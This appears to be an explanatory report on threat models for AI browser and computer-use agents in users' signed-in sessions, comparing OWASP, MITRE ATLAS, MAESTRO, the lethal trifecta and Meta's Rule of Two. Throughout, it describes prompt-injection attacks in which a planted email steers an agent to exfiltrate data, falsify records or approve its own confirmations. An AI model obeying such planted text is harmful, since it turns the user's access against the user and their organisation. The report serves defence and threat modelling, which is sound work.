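# Threat models for browser and computer-use agents acting inside authenticated sessions

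## Browser agents, signed-in sessions and threat models

A browser agent is an AI model that works in a loop, reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating for a user. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop, including its files and applications. People use both for tasks they would otherwise do by hand, such as comparing flights, filling in forms or copying invoices between systems. Onofri (2025) gives the example of entering Barcelona's public holidays in a staff calendar in *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, a talk for the web standards body W3C. A person can look up the dates and type them in, or a programmer can write a script that downloads the dates, logs in and enters them. An agent needs only a request in plain words. It works out the steps itself, and at some point it asks to use the person's credentials.

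Once a browser agent is working in a signed-in session, whoever steers it can act with the user's access. Besides the user, this can include anyone who wrote a web page or email the agent reads. A threat model sets out in advance what is protected, who the attackers are, what they can do, what is trusted and what counts as a breach.

Suppose an office worker is signed in to webmail, the company's customer database and a payments site, each open in a browser tab. The worker asks an agent to read the inbox and update the customer records with anything new, mostly changed phone numbers and addresses. Nearly all the emails come from customers, but one comes from an attacker.

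### The agent loop

The model reaches the browser only through the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, 17 in the current version, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model replies with a request, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model answers in text without requesting another action or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

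In the office worker's task, the first screenshot shows the inbox, and the model outputs a click on the top message. The next screenshot shows the message, which contains a new phone number. Over the next steps, the model directs the harness to go to the database tab, click the customer's record and type the number. The model chooses each step based on the last result rather than following a script, so agents can handle unfamiliar websites, but a page's content can also change what they do next.

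*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that read the page's structure from agents that look at screenshots. The structure, called the Document Object Model (DOM), is a tree of headings, links and buttons that the browser builds from the page's code. An agent that reads only the DOM can miss words inside an image, while an agent that reads screenshots will pick them up, including any that an attacker has placed in an advertisement. Some agents use both, which gives them a fuller view of the page but also gives attackers more places to put text. OpenAI's developer guide also describes a sparser arrangement in which the harness passes on the page's text and a short list of labelled controls, such as a text box for a name and a button that creates a badge.

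The way a model issues actions affects how developers can check them. Claude can request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because a single reply may complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important steps to place that check before each action. OpenAI recommends going further with its GPT-6 Astra model and letting it write short programs, with loops and conditions, that operate the interface. The harness then has to confine the program as a whole, whereas it can refuse individual actions when it receives them one at a time. One of OpenAI's sample harnesses, for example, refuses everything except screenshots and left clicks on one control.

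### Cookies, sessions and origins

The basic web protocol does not link separate requests from the same person, so websites use cookies to do this. When the office worker signs in to webmail with a password, the server returns a cookie, a short string that the browser stores and sends with later requests to that site. The server uses the string to find the worker's account and responds accordingly. An authenticated session is state of this kind, in a browser or an application, that makes a service treat each request as coming from the signed-in user.

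In session inheritance, an agent uses sessions that the user has already opened, without credentials of its own. For example, when the agent clicks something in the user's webmail, the browser attaches the session cookie to the request, and the mail server treats the request as the user's own. Some sites try to detect and block automated browsers, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns users, but the cookie itself doesn't show that a model chose the click.

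Several product features depend on the fact that a browser holding a user's cookies can be signed in as that user. The browser in Anthropic's desktop app has an "Import cookies" button that lets users stay signed in to sites after moving from Chrome or Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. In its help page *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, OpenAI tells former users of the withdrawn browser not to share cookie or session files with other people.

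Hiding a password from the model protects the password but little else. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, the user types the password into a form that bypasses the model, so an attacker who gains influence over the agent cannot learn the password and log in elsewhere. But OpenAI explains that the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. During that time, an attacker who can steer the agent can use the session without the password.

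Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep websites apart. The policy stops scripts from one origin reading data from another, where an origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. If the worker's webmail is at mail.example.com and the payments site is at pay.example.com, they are separate origins because their host names differ. The inbox and drafts folder at mail.example.com share an origin. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the usual example of a user who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next. The policy keeps the malicious page from reading the bank's page or its cookies, even if the attacker embeds the bank's page in an iframe (a window inside the attacker's own page), unless the bank explicitly allows the contact.

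The rule restricts scripts, but a person can read a number in one tab and type it into another, and an agent that operates the browser as a person does can do the same. The office worker's task depends on this, because the agent has to copy phone numbers from the mail origin to the database origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents in early 2026. They conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the separation between websites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

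### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

Prompt injection is text or images in content the agent reads that the model treats as instructions. In the example, the attacker's email looks like a customer enquiry but contains a passage meant for the agent. Shapira and colleagues break such an attack into four stages. First, the attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will read it. Second, the harness collects it with the rest of the page. Third, the model treats it as part of its task and revises its plan. Fourth, the harness carries out the new plan with whatever access it has. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, without finding a flaw in the webmail site or stealing a password.

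Models can follow instructions planted in a web page because the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's content all arrive as one input. Developers label the parts by source and train models to give the labels weight, but a trained tendency is weaker than a rule that software enforces. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation, and they use the same ability to understand an email as to understand an instruction inside it.

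Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because the office worker wants the agent to act on what the emails contain. For example, a customer's emailed request for a change of address is untrusted text, yet the agent is supposed to fulfil it. An attacker's request can look much the same. Shapira and colleagues exploit this resemblance by phrasing the injected text as helpful guidance for the task at hand, whereas older attacks told the model outright to disregard its instructions.

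Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist such commands, and it uses classifiers that scan screenshots and other results and prompt the model to check whether a suspicious instruction came from the user. It still advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions. Onofri adds that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. An agent that ignores a malicious email once may therefore obey it the next time.

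Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can do this through any action that sends something out, such as replying to an email, submitting a form on the attacker's website, or visiting a web address that contains the data. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists both exfiltration and prompt injection as risks of a newer kind of action, in which a website offers functions directly to ChatGPT and ChatGPT uses them in the user's signed-in session. These functions may do things that no button on the page does. Prompt injection and exfiltration can each occur without the other. An injected instruction may lead to a false record or an unwanted payment without leaking any data, and an agent may send a customer list to the wrong person by mistake.

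### What each kind of deployment inherits

The damage an injected instruction can do depends heavily on where the agent runs. The most confined deployment is an assistant that receives only the text of a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive browsers pass the model limited information in a fixed format, and they placed the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox toward the restrictive end at the time of their tests. Such an assistant holds no session, but it can still receive private material, such as the text of an open inbox.

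The opposite design puts the agent inside the user's own browser. The Claude in Chrome extension works on the page the user has open, with the accounts the user is already signed in to, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Chrome plugin for ChatGPT in nearly the same terms. Shapira and colleagues note that such an extension can reach the browser's tabs and active sessions and, given the right permissions, local files. The purpose of the design is to spare users from signing in again to, for example, an internal dashboard. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions that ChatGPT may itself suggest Chrome when an existing session would help. OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, offered a middle option. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's description of a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored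 existing cookies and had no access to the user's accounts without specific approval. Atlas has since been retired, so experiments on it describe a product that is no longer available.

An agent with its own browser falls between these two cases. Both ChatGPT's desktop app and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's app for delegated tasks, have a built-in browser on the user's machine, and ChatGPT's cloud browser runs remotely. None of them starts with the user's cookies or open tabs, but they soon acquire sessions. When a Cowork user imports cookies, every site in the list is selected by default, and the user has to deselect any that shouldn't be imported. Banking, email and sign-in providers are labelled and listed first. Sign-in providers need particular care because a session with one can open other services that accept its login. Anthropic cautions that whatever the user signs in to remains available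 in future sessions on that computer. Shapira and colleagues call remote agents that keep logins in this way "semi-stateful". For a security team, the sessions the browser holds when a task runs matter more than whether it began empty.

OpenAI's Dots, the most prominent current case, are ChatGPT assistants that take on continuing jobs and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2, 2026 that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that a dot can also, with permission, fill in website logins saved in a password manager, and that the user approves every purchase.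 Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that after the user approves a login once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

A dot therefore takes nothing from the user's own browser, but after a few weeks it may hold sessions at many of the same services and work in them while the user is asleep. Outsiders may soon have another way to reach it. Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a scheduling thread. Unless OpenAI filters the senders, anyone who learns the address could send the agent text to read.

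Desktop agents vary more than any other group. ChatGPT's Computer plugin operates applications on the user's own machine, and on a Mac it needs permission to record the screen and control other programs. The user can limit which applications it may use. The same-origin policy governs only web content, so it does not separate those applications, such as a mail program and a spreadsheet, from each other. Anthropic's reference set-up for computer use has the same abilities but inherits almost nothing from the user's machine, because it runs in a container with its own Linux desktop, browser and a few office programs. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, and to limit network access.

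In the office worker's case, the four deployments expose different things to the same email:

| Deployment | What the agent holds at the start | What the attacker's email could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that receives page text | The text of the open page | The assistant's answer, which may mislead the worker |
| Agent in the worker's own browser | Every open session | Mail, customer records and payments |
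| Agent in a separate browser | No sessions | Mail and customer records, if the worker signs in to those two only |
| Desktop agent on the worker's machine | Open applications, files and the worker's browser | All three sites, and files such as an exported customer list |

### What a threat model contains

Onofri organises the work around four questions from Adam Shostack, who wrote a 2014 book on threat modelling. Answering the first, "What are we working on?", means describing the system. For the office worker, the description includes the three sites and their sessions, the harness, the model, and every point at which outside text enters. Outside text enters through the inbox, and it may also enter through the customer database if customers can write in some of its fields.

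Answering "What can go wrong?" involves describing the attacker, and a good threat model is specific about the attacker's abilities. Shapira and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can post comments, place advertisements or send emails, but cannot alter the agent's code, hijack a browser session or see the model's reasoning. They also assume that the user hands over the task and does not watch. That last assumption matters a great deal because ChatGPT's cloud browser is designed to ask for confirmation before a payment. An attacker can move the worker's money through it only if the agent fails to ask or the worker approves without reading. A threat model will therefore overstate the risk of such a product if it leaves out confirmation, and may understate it if it assumes an attentive user.

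Shostack's third question is "What are we going to do about it?" In the example, the errand does not involve the payments site, so the worker could easily sign out of it first or use a browser that was never signed in to it. The inbox and the database are harder to deal with because the errand needs both.

To answer the last question, "Did we do a good job?", the team has to test its earlier answers. With agents, it has to do this often because vendors change the products every few weeks. A single successful test is also weak evidence, since a model can respond differently to the same input.

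A frame, meaning a general way of building a threat model, determines in advance which of these matters to make precise. Some frames list threats or limit which abilities an agent may combine. Others follow data from one website to another, or identify whose authority an action uses. This last concern goes back to older work on the "confused deputy", a program that holds one party's authority and is led by another to misuse it. Frames differ most on whether the defender may count on the model to recognise an attack, on the harness to block it, or on the user to notice it. They can also differ on what counts as a breach. Suppose the attacker really is a customer, and the email asks the agent to change a phone number. The agent has done its job if the number is in the attacker's own record, but if it is in someone else's, the same clicks on the same site have let an outsider change the company's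 data.

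## Threat lists and limits on combined abilities

Once a security team has described its system, it can answer "What can go wrong?" by working through an existing list of threats. It can also look at what the agent can do and prohibit certain combinations of abilities. Most of these lists and limits apply to AI agents or software in general, so the team has to work out what they imply for an agent in a signed-in session.

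### STRIDE and the OWASP top ten

STRIDE is the oldest of the lists. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it at Microsoft in 1999 as a reminder of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team draws a diagram of its system and checks whether any of the six could happen at each part. Microsoft still documents STRIDE, which has no numbered editions.

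All six STRIDE threats could apply to the office worker's agent. The customer database treats the agent's requests as the worker's own (spoofing), and a stranger who can send an email may gain the worker's access (elevation of privilege). Under the stranger's influence, the agent could enter a false phone number (tampering), send out the customer list (information disclosure), or delete so many records that the sales staff can't work (denial of service). Repudiation is easy to overlook. The database logs every change under the worker's name, so the log alone can't show whether the worker, the agent or the sender of an email caused a false entry. These threats show that the account is worth protecting, which the team probably knew, but STRIDE has no category for text that a model mistakes for instructions, which is what gives the stranger access.

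The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, does cover that step. OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains the list and released the 2026 edition in December 2025. That edition was still the current one on OWASP's website at the start of December 2026. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

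Four of the ten entries apply directly to a signed-in session. In Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker changes the agent's goal, as the malicious email does. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers harmful use of actions the agent is supposed to have, such as sending email. Identity and Privilege Abuse covers misuse of the agent's access, in this case to the worker's sessions. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation concerns people who rely on the agent too readily, like a worker who approves a payment because the agent proposed it. A fifth entry, Memory and Context Poisoning, matters for agents that keep notes between tasks.

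The remaining entries are Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes rogue agents as compromised agents whose actions conflict with their original purpose. These five matter less for a single browser agent, though code execution is a serious concern for a desktop agent that can open a terminal.

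OWASP pairs the list with a principle it calls "least agency". The security company Aikido summarises this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For the office worker, this would mean using a browser signed in to two sites instead of three.

The list is based on its contributors' experience and judgement. OWASP describes its guidance as data-driven, but the announcement gives no incident counts, and some contributors sell products for the risks on the list. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* pairs entries with features of the company's Prisma AIRS product. The entries aren't necessarily wrong, but a team shouldn't treat their order as a measured ranking.

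### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is much more detailed. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it as a companion to ATT&CK, its catalogue of the ways attackers break into computer networks. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting in or taking data out. The techniques listed under each tactic are ways of achieving that aim. The 2026.05 release had about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

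Several techniques closely describe the office worker's situation. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers an attacker who plants text through anything that accepts outside input, including email and customer-service tickets, and waits for an AI system to read it. Drive-by Compromise is the equivalent for an agent that visits a malicious website. AI Agent Clickbait, which is specific to computer-use agents and AI browsers, covers deceptive pages that get them to press a button, copy code or go to another page. MITRE's examples of exfiltration through an agent's tools include sending emails and updating customer records, which the worker's agent might do on any normal day.

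The same attack looks like this in the two catalogues:

| Step in the attack | OWASP entry | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives and waits in the inbox | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| The model adopts the email's instruction | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection |
| The agent acts with the worker's access | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
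| The agent emails out the customer list | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The agent deletes customer records | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The instruction stays in the agent's memory | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning |

A false phone number is harder to classify because the agent doesn't destroy anything or send anything out. It counts as tool misuse in OWASP's terms and falls under ATLAS's broad aim of Impact, which includes tampering with data.

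In June 2026, MITRE added two session-cookie techniques to ATLAS that could be mistaken for session inheritance. They concern an attacker who steals a cookie, for instance from browser storage, and loads it into their own browser. With session inheritance, the cookie stays in the worker's browser, where the attacker gets the agent to use it. A defence that ties a cookie to one device would stop an attacker from using a stolen cookie but would have no effect on the malicious email.

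MITRE also labels each technique by where it has been shown to work. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a realistic test or red-team exercise, and "realized" ones in a real incident. Exfiltration and data destruction through an agent's tools are both "realized", while clickbait, drive-by compromise and prompt infiltration are "demonstrated". These labels are the closest any of the lists comes to a priority order. But they cover all kinds of agents, so a real theft through a coding agent would count as much as one through a browser. MITRE (2026) has also begun building playbooks that let defenders rehearse attacks. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, a simpler setting than a browser with several open accounts.

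### MAESTRO and the W3C model

Ken Huang published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and outside services. A team using it looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers.

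MAESTRO has no separate layer for the signed-in browser. The harness falls under agent frameworks, and the browser profile, with its cookies, probably falls under deployment and infrastructure. The webmail site and the attacker belong to the ecosystem layer. The malicious email therefore passes through at least three layers, and a team that examined them one at a time could miss the attack. Onofri recommends MAESTRO mainly for systems with several agents working together, and notes that it already lists many AI threats.

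Of the five lists, only the model from W3C's Threat Modeling Community Group is specifically about agentic browsers. It is also the least finished. In September 2025, Onofri (2025) told W3C's public security mailing list that work on the model had started, and the accompanying talk outlines it. Onofri divides the system's components into four groups taken from an existing model called SAIF: application, model, infrastructure and data. The threats marked on the diagram include prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, insecure handling of the model's output, theft or poisoning of the model, misinformation, and ordinary web vulnerabilities. To find more, participants play a card game called Elevation of ML. A player draws a threat, argues that it applies somewhere on the diagram, and scores a point if it does.

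A company that buys its agent from a vendor can address only some of these threats. The vendor has to deal with theft of the model, while the company decides which accounts the browser is logged in to. The diagram is little help with that decision because it has one box for the web and none for the user's accounts. The office worker's mail, customer database and payments site are all in the same box as the attacker's website. Onofri warns against importing ready-made models without checking the results, and a team using this diagram would have to divide up the web box before it could say much about sessions.

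### What the lists leave undecided

Threat lists help teams catch omissions. After reading OWASP's entries, a team that had thought only about stolen data might ask what happens when the agent's memory carries an instruction into a later task. The consultancy Thoughtworks makes a related case for ATLAS in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), reporting that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

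But a shared list doesn't show a team what to fix first. Suppose two companies use the same browser agent for the same errand, but at one the worker is also signed in to the payments site. Both companies would tick the same OWASP entries and ATLAS techniques, although the one with the payments login could lose far more money. Ticking entries separately can also hide how they combine. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, another vendor's commentary, describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. In the office worker's case, fixing one point in the chain could make several other entries much less urgent.

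Threat lists can also leave out kinds of attack. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* criticises earlier threat models of agentic browsers for concentrating on prompt injection and overlooking social engineering, the ordinary tricks that web pages use to deceive people. A fake prize or a false virus warning contains no hidden instruction to the model, yet an agent may fall for it as a person would. The criticism applies less to ATLAS, whose clickbait entry covers deceptive buttons and visual cues, than to a team that reads "goal hijack" and looks only for concealed text. OWASP's entry on trust covers people who believe the agent too easily, so it doesn't address an agent that believes a deceptive page.

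W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for groups that design web standards, has them record three other things that a threat list cannot supply: their assumptions, the responsibilities they leave to others, and the risk that remains after their chosen responses. The office worker's company, for example, might assume that the vendor's classifier will catch most malicious emails, and no catalogue entry would reveal that assumption.

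### The lethal trifecta

Limits on combined abilities take much less work to apply than threat lists. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asks whether an agent can reach private data, whether it reads untrusted content, and whether it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. If it does all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, have the agent collect the private data, and receive it through the outgoing channel. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give the instruction, or no way to receive the data.

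Willison supports the argument with 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which researchers showed this kind of attack on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator. The cases establish that the combination is exploitable in products from many vendors, but not how often criminals exploit it. In almost every case the vendor responded quickly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left.

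That remedy works poorly for a browser agent. As Willison points out, even a request to load an image can carry data out, and a browser makes such requests constantly. The office worker's webmail has all three parts of the trifecta by itself: private correspondence, messages from strangers and a send button.

Willison doesn't consider filtering an adequate defense. Vendors often advertise that their detection products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording an email until one version gets through, so a filter that stops most attempts may only delay a patient attacker. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three parts together, and was still applying the idea to new products in 2026.

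The trifecta leaves out harm that involves no theft, such as a false record or an unwanted payment. Participants in a W3C web standards meeting raised this in November 2025, according to the draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). One objected to the term "private data" because access to capabilities is what matters, and reading private data is only one of them. Another compared the problem to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a command to a different site or device. An attacker can change a home router's settings this way without seeing the router's reply.

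### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a broader version on October 31, 2025, and credited both Willison's trifecta and a similarly named rule from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
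- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means making a lasting change to something such as a record, a setting or an account balance. With this addition, the rule covers a false phone number as well as a stolen customer list. Property B is also wider than Willison's version, since the payments site is a sensitive system even if nothing on it is secret. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) agreed that the trifecta had covered only data theft and welcomed the addition of "changing state". He called the rule the best practical advice available while no one has a reliable defence against prompt injection.

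Meta uses the word "session" for the life of one context window, the text that the model works from. An authenticated session can outlast it. If the worker closes the agent's conversation and opens a new one, Meta's session ends, but the cookies remain and the browser is still signed in. Starting a new conversation therefore removes the malicious email from the context window but does not change property B.

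Each permitted pair means giving something up. Meta illustrates them with three hypothetical agents, and the office worker's errand can be fitted to the same pairs:

| Pair | Meta's example | The office worker's errand |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with C restricted | A travel assistant that asks a person to confirm every action and does not visit web addresses it has constructed itself | The agent proposes changes and the worker confirms each one |
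| A and C, with B restricted | A research assistant whose browser starts without saved sessions | The agent cannot open the inbox or the database |
| B and C, with A restricted | A coding agent that reads only material from vetted authors | The agent reads only mail from trusted senders |

The research assistant is the example closest to this subject. It has to fill in forms, send requests to any website and read whatever comes back, so it needs both A and C. Meta compensates by running the browser in a restrictive sandbox with no preloaded session data. The agent gets little private information beyond the user's request, and the user learns how that information might be shared. In his notes on *Agents Rule of Two*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, approves of this measure for browser agents. He also likes that the travel assistant keeps some outgoing actions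 within limits, where Willison would remove the ability altogether.

Meta's rule is that an agent must not work autonomously if its task needs all three properties and cannot move to a fresh context window. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide "another reliable means of validation". The rule also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet with A and C, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with its external communication disabled. By then, the model may already have read a malicious page. It could no longer send anything out, but if it could still edit internal records, it could follow the page's instructions and make harmful changes. Property C includes both editing records and communicating externally, so a cautious developer would have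 to disable both.

### The office worker's errand under the rule

By default, the worker's agent has all three properties. It reads mail from strangers, can open the inbox, customer records and payments site, and can send messages, edit records and move money. The webmail tab alone gives it all three properties, which breaks the rule.

Two of the permitted pairs keep the agent from completing its task. Without saved sessions, it can't read the mail or reach the database. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it ignores most of the customers whose details it is supposed to update. The company could count every existing customer as trusted, but an attacker may be a customer or may have broken into a customer's email account. Bargury sees the same difficulty in Meta's own email example, since spam and private correspondence arrive in the same inbox and something has to tell them apart.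 For the coding agent, Bargury doubts that developers can reliably trace who wrote each piece of code, because most contributions aren't digitally signed.

The remaining pair lets the agent read everything but requires the worker to approve each change. This can work if the worker sees enough to judge the change. An approval box that shows only a new phone number would hide the attack described earlier, in which one customer changes another's record. The worker would also need to see who sent the request and whose record it would alter. Even then, the harness would have to stop the agent from opening web addresses it has written itself, since a single visit could send data out without any change for the worker to approve.

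The same reasoning applies to any general-purpose agent in a user's own browser profile. It can read any page, use any open account and click on anything, so it breaks the rule before the user gives it a task. The rule takes seconds to apply, but the result is the same for every such agent, however well the developer has trained the model or designed the confirmation prompts. Counting properties also ignores how much could be lost. If the worker signs out of the payments site, the attacker can no longer reach the company's money, but the agent still has all three properties.

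### Harm within the permitted pairs

Meta's diagram labelled the overlap of A (untrustworthy input) and C (the ability to change state) "safe". Soon after praising the rule, Willison argued in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* that this combination can cause harm even without access to private data or systems. Willison added that an exception for this combination would spoil the simplicity that makes the rule useful.

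Part of the objection is answered by Meta's definition of B, since an agent that lacks B has no access to any sensitive system, and whatever it changes should matter little to its user. Meta has since relabelled the overlaps "lower risk". But this answer depends on someone having correctly identified every sensitive system. A browser with no cookies that runs inside an office network may still reach a printer or router that trusts any machine on that network, as in the router example from the W3C meeting. It could also post spam on other people's websites, which might not harm the user.

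An agent with A and B but no free use of C can still mislead the person it works for. If the malicious email supplies a false bank account number, the agent may repeat it in a summary, and the worker may make the payment by hand. Meta acknowledges such misinformation but classes it as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not address. The consequences could still be large for a company that acts on the agent's summaries.

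An agent with B and C may cause harm through its own errors, such as sending a customer list to the wrong colleague. Meta lists mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. It describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

Memory makes the pairs less secure over time. Bargury asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, a question that will matter more as agents keep persistent notes. If it doesn't, an agent could read a malicious page in a session with no private access, write the page's instruction into its notes, and follow it in a later session with full access, though each session would comply with the rule. MITRE lists a related technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, in which planted text instructs the model to wait for a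 later message or keyword. This bypasses safeguards that restrict the agent only during the exchange in which it reads untrusted content. The customer database could also become a form of memory by accident, if the agent copies text from an email into a record and later trusts that record.

Limits on abilities also do little to prevent small harms from permitted actions. One participant in the W3C meeting said that a website could still steer a shopping agent with a maximum price toward a slightly more expensive product within that limit. The participant argued that people respond differently to sales tactics, but many users share the same agent, so one successful trick could work on all of them. Another participant replied that a more expensive sweater is less frightening than a merchant who can read the user's email, and that blocking the worst outcomes would still be worthwhile. Meta likewise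 aims its Rule of Two at the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

When an agent needs all three properties, safety depends on supervision. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. At the W3C meeting, one participant called this kind of fatigue the biggest problem with human approval, and another noted that when a website asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes" itself. Approval therefore has to come through the harness, so that the model cannot give it.

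Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want, such as background processes, will not fit the rule easily because nobody is there to approve actions. For example, when one of OpenAI's dots, which are now widely available, works while its user is away, either the user has to return to approve an action or the product has to check it another way. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could do this checking, but that would bring back some of the dependence on a model's judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

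## Following data between websites

Willison's trifecta and Meta's rule count an agent's abilities regardless of which websites it uses them on. An agent needs the same abilities to copy a phone number from the inbox to the customer database as it does to copy the customer list into an attacker's web form. Other threat models treat the agent as a channel between places that should stay separate, so a team using one works out where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

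### Trust zones and violations

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* sets out a threat model that follows data between websites. Trail of Bits, a security company, published it in January 2026 after breaking into several agentic browsers. The company did not name the browsers because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

The model has four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers usually run the AI model, and whatever reaches them is out of the user's control. Each browsing origin, such as the worker's webmail, is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites. Four classes of violation describe data moving between these zones without adequate control:

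| Violation | What moves | Example from the office worker's errand |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads the attacker's email |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads a customer record |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a website | The agent types a phone number into a record |
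| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent visits a web address that contains a customer's details |

Everything in the table except CTX_OUT also happens when a task goes normally, so one violation proves little. Trail of Bits looks at how violations combine. INJECTION alone can only misinform the user. In one demonstration, a planted document led an agent to give a false account of the first Moon landing. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaks the conversation, which may contain nothing sensitive. If CTX_IN is also possible, the agent can open a site where the user is signed in, read private data there and send it to the attacker. This attack worked because the agent inherited the user's sessions.

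Trail of Bits used INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN to make an agent silently sign the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information, believing the account is their own. A team that considers only which sessions an attacker could use would miss this attack, because the attacker supplies the session.

The company reports no success rates, so its demonstrations show that these paths exist in released products but not how reliably an attacker could use them. A list of approved websites is a weak barrier, since the researchers got data out through requests to approved domains and through ordinary web searches.

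Trail of Bits compares the attacks to two older ones. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a trusted site's page, and the visitor's browser runs it with that site's access. In cross-site request forgery, the attack raised at the W3C meeting, a site accepts a request from a malicious page because the visitor's browser sends their cookie with it. Prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting because the model treats data as instructions. The agent's automatic use of cookies resembles request forgery.

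The problem is worse than forgery because an agent reads the other site's reply and can pass it on, whereas a forger normally can't see it. Websites usually defend against scripting by removing code from whatever outsiders submit. That defence doesn't work here because, as Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, an injected instruction is plain text and contains no code to remove.

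### A same-origin policy for agents

The ordinary same-origin policy restrains scripts and not agents, a gap that Roesner and Kohlbrenner also examined in released browsers. Trail of Bits recommends extending the policy to cover the agent. The harness would keep a list of origins for each chat and add to it whenever a tool loads a page or the user attaches something. Each file would count as a separate origin. The list then determines which requests the agent may make:

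- **No origins:** the agent may make any request.
- **One origin:** the agent may make requests to that origin only.
- **Several origins:** the agent may make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

A web search returns text from many sites at once and can also send data out, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

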